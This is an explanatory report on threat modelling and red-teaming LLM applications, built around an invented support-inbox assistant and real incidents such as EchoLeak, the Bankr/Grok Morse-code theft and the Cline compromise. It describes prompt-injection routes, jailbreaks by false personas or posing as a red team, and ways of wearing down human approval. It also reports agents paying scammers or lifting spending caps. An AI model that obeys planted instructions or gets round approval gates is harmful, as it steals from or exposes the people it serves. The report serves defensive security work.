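# Testing the Defences of LLM Applications Against Realistic Attackers

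## What is being defended, and what is a threat model?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and continues it, one short fragment at a time. Companies build these models into products such as a chatbot on a bank's website, a tool that writes code, or a program that answers customers' mail. Such a product is called an LLM application, and it includes the model, written instructions, data sources, tools, filters and monitoring. An LLM application that takes actions through its tools, such as sending email or running code, is called an agent.

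People attack LLM applications to obtain forbidden content, to steal data or money, or to disrupt a service. Owners add defences and need to know whether those defences would stop an attacker who has a goal, learns from failed attempts and has limited time and money. One way to find out is to use a red team, meaning people or programs that look for weaknesses by attacking a system with its owner's permission. A red team's findings depend heavily on what it treats as the target and which attacker it imitates.

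It is easy to define the target of an attack too narrowly. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger pipelines. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) separates the trained model from the product built on it, and the product from its surroundings, which include monitoring, engineering staff and users. A model that behaves well alone can become dangerous once somebody connects it to a payment tool. The surroundings can also help with defence, because an owner who notices an attack can ban the attacker or fix the weakness.

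### An invented example: the support-inbox assistant

In this invented example, an online shop has connected an LLM assistant to its support inbox. The assistant's users are eight support employees, who give it tasks in a chat window and can read a log of what it did. Customers are not users and can only send emails to the inbox, as can anyone else who knows the address.

The assistant's data are those emails and their attachments, the order database (names, addresses, purchases, delivery status, past refunds) and the shop's written refund policy. Its three tools let it look up any order, send a reply, and refund up to $100 on an order to the card used to pay for it. The model belongs to an AI developer, so the shop can change the instructions and the tools but cannot see inside the model. The developer charges the shop per request.

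### One stream of text

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to deal with a complaint about a missing parcel. The application's software assembles a text from the system prompt, which holds the shop's standing instructions, followed by the employee's request and the customer's email. The software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next token. If the model outputs a request to look up the order, ordinary code looks it up, adds the order record to the text and runs the model again.

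Nothing in that procedure firmly separates the customer's email from the shop's instructions. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) describe the inputs as joined into "a single stream of text". *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) attributes the problem to the network's design, in which the same layers process trusted and untrusted tokens with no hard boundary between them.

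In SQL injection, a similar weakness in older software, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never treats the user's data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that LLMs may never get an equivalent protection, because a model only predicts the next token. The post gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate.

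Developers use tags to mark which text comes from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. Training is supposed to make the model rank these sources, so that it uses tool output as information but never follows instructions in it. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much the tags affect the way the model internally represents text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from the model's internal states. Since the wording never varied between tags, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a small open model. With correct tags, the classifier gave the model's reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with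 no tags and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as user text, so the style of the passages had more influence than their tags.

The measurement also correlates with whether attacks succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. For the shop, the worry is an email that sounds like a supervisor's instruction.

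### When the user attacks, and when the user is the victim

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer forbids. An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions that a third party plants in content the application reads, to make the application act against its user. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) notes that in this second case "the users are the victims". *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) says that jailbreaks usually concern content that is harmful to the public, whereas prompt injections target particular people, for instance by leaking their files or sending email in their name.

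At the shop, an employee who tries to coax the model into writing malware is attempting a jailbreak. A customer whose email tells the assistant to include someone else's home address in its reply is attempting indirect prompt injection. The employee sees every answer and has an account that the shop can close, whereas the customer has no account with the assistant and sees a reply only if one arrives.

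The literature varies in how it uses the terms "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection". Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, allow that jailbreaking can be a subclass or a goal of prompt injection. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also has a category of direct prompt injection, in which the user types the overriding instructions. The attacker's identity matters more for planning a test than the label given to the attack.

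### The main kinds of defence

Six kinds of defence recur, and the invented shop has some version of each.

| Kind of defence | How it works | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Instructions tell the model how to treat untrusted text, or markers show where that text begins and ends. | The system prompt states the refund rules, and markers surround each email. |
| Training | The model's developer trains it to refuse forbidden requests and ignore instructions inside data. | The shop relies on the AI developer's training. |
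| Guardrail | A separate filter checks inputs or outputs and blocks what it judges unsafe. | A small classifier scans incoming emails for planted instructions. |
| Permission gate | Ordinary code outside the model decides which actions the agent may take. | Code rejects refunds above $100, second refunds on an order and refunds to a different card. |
| Human confirmation | A person approves an action before it happens. | An employee approves each refund above $50. |
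| Monitoring | Software or staff watch activity and respond to suspicious patterns. | The shop logs emails, tool calls and refunds, and an alert goes out when a day's refunds pass $1,000. |

*Same Bytes, Different Authority* (2026) similarly sorts research defences by the layer at which they act, from training the model and marking text to isolating untrusted data from the program's control flow. Prompting, training and guardrails mostly lower the chance that the model acts on a bad instruction. They can also fail together. NIST cautions that detection systems can themselves be attacked and may share failures with the model they monitor.

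Permission gates and human confirmation limit the damage once the model has gone wrong, and David C would put most of the design effort there. The post passes on the rule that while an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The shop breaks this rule because its assistant can look up a stranger's order while handling a customer's email, even though the customer cannot, and no permission gate stops it.

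### The five parts of a threat model

A threat model, a term from cybersecurity, is a description of who might attack a system and how. A usable one for an LLM application states who the attacker is and specifies their goal, knowledge, access, budget and constraints.

The goal is the outcome the attacker wants. NIST lists four kinds of goal: making a service unavailable, making it act wrongly, extracting private information, and getting around restrictions on its use. A test needs a narrower goal, such as "a refund on goods that arrived", so that the tester can tell whether the attack worked.

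Knowledge is what the attacker has learned about the application's design, such as which model it runs on, its instructions and its filters. Access is what the attacker can observe or interact with. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, while one with white-box access can also see the model's weights and internal states. Nasr and colleagues also describe an intermediate setting, in which the attacker receives the model's probabilities for each possible next token. Someone who plants text in an email usually has less than black-box access, because they control only part of the input and may never see the full output.

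The budget is the attacker's money, time, computing power and number of tries. Research attacks can use a very large number of queries. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, a well-known automated method, makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to tune a suffix of only 20 tokens. At one email a minute, the shop's attacker would need almost six months to send that many messages. Wang and colleagues want realistic black-box tests to limit queries, because the owner of a live product can ban users and patch weaknesses.

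Constraints are the conditions that an attack must satisfy to be useful. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives examples from outside language models. Someone who streams a pirated boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, as long as viewers can still follow the fight. A spammer can write anything that still delivers the advertisement. A thief who holds a stolen phone up to a mask to unlock it has no onlooker to deceive.

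Published threat models are often incomplete. *PromptSleuth* (2025), which proposes a detector for prompt injection, describes a "malicious customer" who wants disallowed content, private data or hidden actions, knows only what an ordinary user can observe, and cannot access the weights or the system prompt. This specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, but it lets the customer send unlimited prompts, which few real products would allow.

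One complete threat model for the invented shop might be as follows. A customer with a genuine $45 order wants a refund while keeping the goods. The customer knows that software answers the shop's emails, but not which model it uses or what its instructions are. The customer can send emails and read the replies, and is willing to spend one evening and send about ten messages. The customer must also avoid looking like a fraudster, because the order carries a real name and address. A criminal group with two hundred accounts would need a separate threat model. Researchers disagree about how much power a test should give the attacker, but writing the choice down makes it easier to assess.

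### Easy to formalise, or drawn from life

The standard threat model in image recognition research is an example of one chosen for convenience. Given an image *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker may add any change δ that satisfies ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and wins if the classifier mislabels *x* + δ. The size limit is ε, and *p* determines how size is measured. With *p* = ∞, for instance, the limit applies to the largest change in any single pixel value. This model makes the attacker's task a well-defined optimisation problem and lets different laboratories compare their scores.

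Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in more than fifty papers. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need an altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case. The formula is also a poor measure of how different two images look to a person. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images the formula counts it as a large change.

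Their best-known example is the stop sign. Papers had motivated the formula with an attacker who subtly alters a sign so that self-driving cars miss it. Such an attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which always works and takes no knowledge of machine learning. Similarly, a customer of the shop can falsely claim that the parcel never came. A test made up entirely of planted instructions would miss this lie, although the lie may win the same refund.

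In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) conclude that actual attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and call for precise threat models that take cost into account. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) relays similar criticism of LLM research, namely that jailbreak studies do not state their threat models explicitly and overlook that an attacker might find the same content through a web search.

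The formal version is still useful because everyone knows what counts as a win. Wang and colleagues also point out that even this simple problem remained unsolved more than a decade after researchers posed it, which is a bad sign for messier ones. A threat model copied from past incidents, meanwhile, can miss whatever attackers invent next. Gilmer and colleagues would still consider hypothetical future threats, but would favour situations motivated by real cases.

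### Static attacks, adaptive attacks and the success rate

A threat model should also specify whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker does, the defender has a large advantage. An attack procedure that does not depend on the defence produces a fixed population of inputs, so the defender can collect samples and train a filter on them, as Gilmer and colleagues explain. If the attacker adapts the procedure to the defence, the defender has no fixed population to learn from.

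A static attack is fixed before the defence is built or tested. An adaptive attack is revised in light of how the defence works or responds. If the shop's guardrail blocks an instruction planted in an email, a static test counts that as a success for the defence and ends, whereas an adaptive attacker rewrites the email and sends it again. Nasr and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as a loop of trying, scoring and revising, which a person or a program can run, and used it to break twelve published defences. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the AI centre at NIST, gives the practical reason for testing this way: real adversaries keep looking for new attacks and tailor them to particular targets.

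Testers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. A judge, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether each attack succeeded. This decision needs care because, as *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* stresses, an injection can be present without working. If the assistant reads a planted instruction but carries on with the employee's task, the attack has failed.

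The rate also needs a unit. Suppose five testers each send the shop's assistant 40 emails, for a total of 20 in each of ten scenarios, and eight emails work, or 4% per attempt. If the eight fall in four different scenarios, the rate is 40% per scenario. If four of the five testers got at least one email through, the rate is 80% per attacker with 40 attempts. The rate also depends on how many attempts the red team makes. Wang and colleagues imagine a team that stops after one brilliant jailbreak and reports a failure rate of 100%. If it had also tried 99 that did not work, it would have reported 1% for the same model.

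## What have real attackers done so far?

Reports of attacks on LLM applications often mix three kinds of evidence: researchers' demonstrations on real products, planted instructions that investigators find on live websites, and victims' losses of money or data. A demonstration proves that an attack is possible, but criminals may never have used it. Planted instructions show that somebody tried something, even if no agent obeyed them.

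*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two fraudulent websites that carried instructions for AI agents. The only agents it reports making a payment were ones Zscaler's own researchers had built, in a test with no real money. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) states that these campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report does not show this.

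### Demonstrations on real products

The best-known demonstration is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. It worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email and leak internal data to the outsider, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers were affected.

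Rein Security examined the shopping assistant of an unnamed major retailer in March 2026. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, the chat window had a fairly strong filter to keep conversations on shopping, but the app's ordinary search field did not. A test confined to the chat window would therefore have missed the weakness. The researchers put their instructions in the search field and built a five-stage attack from there, without modifying any production system.

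Demonstrations like these are now common. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts four research teams that broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent Claude for Chrome and agents' stored memories. In November, PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reported an experiment at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed users' policies to lift spending caps.

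The number of attacks researchers have demonstrated is a poor guide to the number of crimes. Researchers can pick a striking target, spend weeks on it and stop once they have proved their point, whereas a thief still has to get the money out. Researchers also tend to publish the attacks that worked, so we cannot use their reports to estimate a success rate.

### What scans of the public web found

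In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections planted on websites. It searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages. Software first looked for well-known phrases, such as those that tell an AI to ignore its instructions. Google's Gemini model then judged the purpose of each suspicious passage and whether it fitted the document around it, and people reviewed the results. The phrase search alone would have been almost useless, because most of the pages it found were educational material about prompt injection.

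Many of the genuine injections were harmless. Some were pranks, and some gave assistants sensible guidance on how to summarise a page. Businesses asked assistants to recommend them over their competitors. Other site owners tried to keep AI agents away, and one tried to lure them to a page that streams text forever.

Google also found malicious instructions meant to steal or destroy data. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* describes pages with instructions for the AI to collect IP addresses and credentials and email them to the attacker. Other pages had instructions to delete every file on the user's machine, an attack Google considered unlikely to work. Google saw little use of the advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and many of the attackers seemed to be individuals running experiments or playing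 pranks.

Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases. They validated the matches partly by hand, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. Censys and Shodan, two services that scan internet-connected machines, supplied another 3,312 injections. The table shows the apparent purposes of the combined set, with some injections appearing in more than one row.

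| Apparent purpose | Injections | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Site operators had planted about 80% of the injections in Common Crawl. The most common template was an instruction for the AI to return random numbers. The typical injection therefore seems to come from a site owner annoyed by automated scraping, rather than from someone trying to steal data. The few attempts to steal data mainly targeted customer-support agents, which are often connected to user data and payment systems.

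Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often models obey instructions embedded in a page. In 5,200 trials across 13 models, compliance reached 8% for smaller models reading the page as plain text, but fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structural markings. These are rates per trial, and the task was to summarise a page, so they do not show how an agent with a payment tool would behave.

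The security company Forcepoint published a report in the same week as Google's, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* presents ten live pages that Forcepoint found by searching for similar phrases. One gives agents a PayPal link and instructions for sending $5,000. Another steers them to a donation link, and a third tells them to delete what looks like a backup directory.

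Some of the ten look less threatening than their labels suggest. A page that Sewani classes as a denial-of-service attack contains a request for a poem about corn. The page with instructions to hand over a secret API key also includes an instruction not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden prize in hacking contests, so it may belong to a puzzle. Sewani concludes that in every case "a real-world action executes", but doesn't identify any agent that acted or any victim.

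Sewani also argues that the same wording on several sites suggests organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of injections. But many of these injections contain nonsensical requests, so people may be copying a joke or an anti-scraping trick from one another.

### Attempts to make money

A few attempts have a clear criminal purpose. In December 2025 Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page selling "military glasses" at a fake discount. Hidden text on the page told any AI system reviewing the advertisement to approve it. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, calls this the first reported attempt of its kind, but says no one has confirmed such an attack succeeding against a deployed ad checker. Unit 42 grades attacks by the attacker's intent, partly because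 defenders rarely see which techniques work, so an attack can be rated "critical" even if no agent has ever obeyed it.

The first of the two campaigns Zscaler described targeted coding agents. The attacker made a website for a fake Python library and filled it with keywords to make it rank highly in searches. The attacker used hidden text and metadata to tell visiting agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 developer licence. Agents could also pay in cryptocurrency, and the page showed human visitors the same payment options. Zscaler linked the attacker to ten code repositories that led to similar sites. SC Media reports that some of these sites asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses.

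Zscaler then built an agent with web browsing and payment tools, and ran it with 26 models. The agent paid with four of them (15%), which were two Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler does not report how many times it tried each model, so the success rate per attempt is unknown. Zscaler gave the agent no spending limit in order to measure the greatest possible exposure, but this probably made little difference, since most limits would allow a $3 charge. Requiring a person to approve every new payee would have mattered more.

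It is unclear whether the scam earned any money. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier attacks.

In the second campaign, a site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to instruct models to treat it as the official address. Whether a model accepted the fake depended on what else Zscaler supplied. No model did when Zscaler included the genuine site. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it appeared alone.

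Criminals can also buy tools for this work. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for programs that hide instructions in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. Calendar invitations are useful to attackers because they can enter the victim's calendar automatically, where an assistant may read them before the victim does. Proofpoint calls the techniques experimental and doubts whether agents would process the text in one of the PDFs. Underhill's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026, revised in November) relies on the same research and says that it did not show the techniques were being widely exploited.

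Legitimate companies plant instructions too. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* reported that Alibaba Cloud had been sending prompts to AI agents to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company described the prompts as a measure against abuse and said it would stop sending them.

### Attacks that caused harm

The clearest financial loss came from an interaction between two AI systems. Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, creates a wallet for every account on the social network X that interacts with it. Its agent, Bankrbot, carries out transfers that users request in public posts. The account of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had one of these wallets. In May 2026 an attacker posted a message in Morse code and got Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply contained a transfer command addressed to Bankrbot, which sent three billion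 tokens to the attacker.

Estimates of the tokens' value range from about $174,000 (BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*) to about $200,000 (the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*). Bankr attributed the loss to prompt injection. The wallet also held a membership token that, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, widened its transfer rights. The developer said 80% of the funds had come back.

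The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте* reports that an earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored Grok's replies, which protected it against this attack, but the developers had not carried that rule over to the newest version. Testing either system alone could easily have missed the problem, since translating Morse code is harmless and Bankrbot was designed to carry out transfer commands.

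Bankr also confirmed a second loss that month, of at least $170,000 from 14 wallets, and promised to compensate users. The cause is less certain. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* again attributes the loss to misplaced trust between Grok and Bankrbot, citing Yu Xian, a co-founder of the security company SlowMist. But Yu Xian's post took that explanation from a reply by Bankrbot, and a chatbot's account of its own failure is weak evidence.

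Users of Cline, a popular AI coding tool, suffered a different kind of harm. In December 2025 its maintainers added an AI agent to sort the bug reports that anyone could file on GitHub, and gave it broad privileges. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) showed that a planted instruction could start a chain of steps leading to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Khan went public on February 9, after the company did not respond. On February 17 somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version, which stayed available for about eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to a bug report with an injection in its title.

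The unauthorised version installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, without the user's consent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, though the number of machines may differ. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) stresses that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that the package contained no malicious code. Even so, an attacker with the same access could have delivered malware. The case also shows how soon criminal use can follow a researcher's demonstration, in this instance after eight days.

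### How attackers use jailbreaks

The companies that run the models are well placed to study jailbreaks because they can see users' prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes hackers who gave Gemini a false role. One group told it to act as a senior security auditor, then used it to look for flaws in router software. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, also gives Gemini a harmless persona before asking it where to tap on the victim's screen. These methods are far simpler than the automated optimisation common in research.

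The attackers can make up for their lack of sophistication with volume. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the hacking group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities. Other groups used software that registers trial accounts automatically or pools accounts from several AI companies, so banning one account does little to stop them.

In October 2026, the security company Straiker reported that criminals had used agents running on Claude, Grok and Kimi against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. According to Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks*, the attackers got around the models' restrictions by posing as an authorised red team. When a model still refused, they reportedly switched to attack code they had already written. The 400 organisations were targeted but not necessarily breached,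 and nobody has independently verified the attacks on all of them. If the account is right, the models refused some requests as intended, but this did not stop the operation.

Providers' reports leave out jailbreaks that the provider failed to notice, and they cannot cover models that attackers run themselves. Use of self-run models may be growing. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers’ autonomous scans* (2026) summarises a study by the security company Bitsight of posts on 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. Jailbreaking was still the most popular AI topic, and discussion of it grew by about three quarters. But skilled criminals were turning to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on rented servers where no provider checks requests or closes accounts. Some remove the model's safety training. For criminals who use open-weight models,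 a commercial model's resistance to jailbreaks matters little unless that model is much more capable.

### What does an attacker stand to gain?

A criminal has many ways to make money, and attacking an LLM application has to compete with the others. A rough formula for the expected profit of one attempt is

*pG* − *c* − *rL*,

where *p* is the chance of success, *G* the gain, *c* the cost, *r* the chance of being caught and *L* the resulting loss. Even a profitable attack is unattractive if phishing, which tricks people instead of software, pays better for the same effort. Proofpoint suspects that this is the main reason criminals have not changed their methods more: deceiving people still works very well.

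It can be hard to earn much from a small *G*, as in Zscaler's $3 scam. If the scammer also paid $150 a month for one of the tools in Proofpoint's report, it would take 50 payments a month to cover that cost. In Zscaler's test, 4 of 26 models fell for the scam. If visiting agents paid at the same rate, the site would need about 325 visits a month from agents able to spend money without asking anyone. Such agents may be harder to find than ordinary readers of a fake software page.

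The balance of risk and reward was very different in the first Bankr theft. In a single public exchange of messages, the attacker got the agent to transfer tokens worth well over $100,000, which it could do without a person's approval. The attacker's profile on X disappeared within minutes, whereas the invented shop's refund-seeking customer had ordered under a real name and could not disappear so easily.

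Reliability also affects attackers' choices. Google notes that compromised AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions dependably. Attackers can avoid this problem by targeting the ordinary software around the model. In early 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals tampering with the components that connect models to other systems, but no breakthrough in bypassing the core security of leading models. In March, a group called TeamPCP claimed to have compromised several popular software projects, including LiteLLM, which links applications to different AI providers. The group stole cloud credentials and made money from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups.

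Attackers have also distributed fake add-ons for agents. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET saw a big rise in suspicious and malicious toolsets. Bitsight found forum members studying a campaign in which more than 800 fraudulent code repositories posed as agent skills or as servers that connect agents to tools. Anyone who installs such an add-on runs the attacker's code directly, so the attacker doesn't need to manipulate the model.

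Attackers' costs are also falling. One seller on a criminal forum offers an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys, so the keys' owners pay for the AI. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, a number Bitsight could not verify.

### Do few sophisticated attacks mean low risk?

The web scans suggest that crude instructions copied from elsewhere make up most of what phrase searches find on public pages. They provide much less evidence about attacks tailored to a particular target, so they don't establish that most owners have little to worry about.

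Suppose, for example, that a phrase search catches 90% of copied injections but only 1% of tailored ones (both numbers are invented). If it finds 900 copied injections and one tailored injection, the best estimate is that 1,000 copied and 100 tailored ones exist. That is one tailored injection for every 10 copied ones, but the search finds only one for every 900. Nobody knows the true detection rates, but a phrase search will tend to miss unusual wording, and it cannot detect planted text that contains false information and no instructions.

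The places searched matter as much as the phrases searched for. Common Crawl skips pages behind logins and most major social networks, and it contains no private email. Google's scan would very probably have missed the message that led to the first Bankr theft, because the attacker posted it on X in Morse code. The number of injections is also a poor guide to damage, since the Cline attack reached thousands of downloads through one bug report.

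Some evidence suggests that email attacks were rare too. Proofpoint, which mainly sells email security, wrote in July 2026 that it had not yet seen hidden instructions in email used regularly or on a large scale. This deserves some weight because the company has little reason to play down a threat it sells protection against. But confirmed cases will overrepresent thefts that are easy to see, such as cryptocurrency thefts, which leave a public record. A company whose assistant leaks a customer's address may never discover it.

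Past attacks also targeted agents that could do less than today's. Attackers have more to gain from an agent that can make payments, send email or publish software than from one that only summarises text. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication for this reason, and because attackers can use agents to reduce their own costs. In Bitsight's study, forum mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and a common protocol for connecting agents to tools rose by 67% over the period. This is only weak evidence of future crime, but it suggests that interest is rising.

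For an individual owner, what their application can do and who can reach it matter more than the average danger on the web. The invented shop's assistant reads email from strangers and can issue small refunds without human approval. Its owner has more reason to worry than the owner of a tool that only summarises public web pages, even if both have seen no attacks so far.

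## How do red teams choose which attacks to test?

A red team has time for only a small fraction of the attacks that might work, so it plans in scenarios. A scenario consists of an attacker with a goal, a route to that goal and a condition for success. A team can choose its scenarios in five steps:

1. List what the application can do and what it can reach.
2. Name the harms that matter.
3. Identify who might want to cause each harm, or might cause it by accident.
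4. Trace the routes open to that person.
5. Rank the resulting scenarios by likelihood, impact and uncertainty.

Downloading a collection of known jailbreaks and running them all is quicker, but the owner of the support-inbox assistant would learn very little about whether a customer could get an undeserved refund.

### Microsoft's experience with more than 100 products

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had completed more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) presents eight lessons from this work. The team records every attack using the same five elements, which it calls a threat model ontology. The table applies these elements to two of the paper's case studies.

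| Element | What it records | Image case | Video case |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | A model that takes images and text | An application that processes videos |
| Actor | The person the team imitates | A hostile user | A hostile user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the method used at each stage, and the exact steps | Place the forbidden request as text on an image | Scan the application's services, then upload a crafted video file |
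| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | Insufficient safety training | An outdated video-processing component |
| Impact | The resulting harm | Content that could help with illegal activities | Possible access to internal systems |

The actor a red team imitates can be harmless. In another case study, the team posed as users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond. A single attack can exploit several weaknesses, and each weakness may need more than one fix.

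Impact is the last element of the record, but Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from it when planning. A team that begins with possible harms and works backwards to the attacker's paths is more likely to find something that matters in practice. To anticipate harms, they look at what the system can do and where people will use it. A large model may understand instructions encoded in base64, for example, but testing a small model for this would probably waste time. The first Bankr theft relied on a similar ability, Grok's translation of Morse code. The setting also matters, because the same model can do much more damage when summarising patient records than when helping someone write fiction.

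Simple methods often work as well as mathematical optimisation, and sometimes better. In one case, a model usually refused forbidden requests in the text input but often complied when the instructions were on an image. In a case involving video, the weakness was the application's old version of FFmpeg, a common video-processing program, rather than the model, so a list of jailbreaks would never have exposed it. A third operation chained handwritten prompt injections, first to learn the names of an application's internal functions and then to produce a script that extracted private user data.

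This evidence all comes from one company's products, and the paper does not report how often simple methods were enough. Also, a team that tries simple attacks first and stops when one works will record mostly simple successes. Starting with simple attacks still makes sense. If one works, the owner already has something to fix, and real attackers have little reason to try anything more elaborate.

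Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from benchmarking. A benchmark lets people compare models on the same set of known harms, while a red team can look for harms that are new or specific to one product. Their team connected a model to speech software to test whether the system could run telephone scams, because existing benchmarks did not cover that kind of persuasion.

The team's later publications deal mainly with agents. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* listed ways agents can fail, based on internal red teaming and interviews with outside practitioners. In June 2026, after a year of testing deployed agents, the team added seven categories in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*. Its testers most consistently exploited failures in human approval. They wore people down with repeated requests, or split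 a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review. Many of the most damaging attacks also depended on learning details of the agent's design, which testers could often get just by asking the agent. Microsoft describes these frequencies in words such as "high", without giving numbers.

*Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) presents an alliance with universities and regional experts to help find new risks. In November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discussed in *Trained to betray* (2026) how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents act against their owners.

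### What can the assistant do, and who could it harm?

In its guidance on threat modelling for AI, Microsoft advises teams to study the system as it actually operates, since design documents tend to simplify it. At the invented shop, the testers would read the assistant's logs and the full text that its software assembles for the model. They would list the assistant's three tools and note which actions, such as small refunds, go ahead without human approval.

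The testers should also list who can write the text that the model reads. Anyone can send an email, and the order database stores names and delivery addresses that customers type themselves. The shop's guardrail scans only emails, so a customer could put an instruction in an address field, and the assistant would read it as part of the order record. Researchers used a similar gap to attack a retailer's shopping assistant through the app's search field.

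For the second step, Microsoft suggests naming what the owner wants to protect and which actions the system should never take. The shop might decide that its assistant must never send one customer's details to someone else, refund an order against the written policy, or insult a customer. These rules guard against different kinds of harm, since an undeserved refund costs the shop money, while a leaked address could help a violent former partner find someone.

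The third step is to ask who would benefit from each harm. A customer might want free goods, a criminal group might want them in bulk, a stranger might want to know where someone lives, and a prankster might just want a funny screenshot. Microsoft's guidance also covers accidents, which can cause the same harms. For instance, if two customers share a name, the assistant might send one of them the other's order details. The testers can check this with little extra work while they test the stranger's scenario.

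### Tracing the routes

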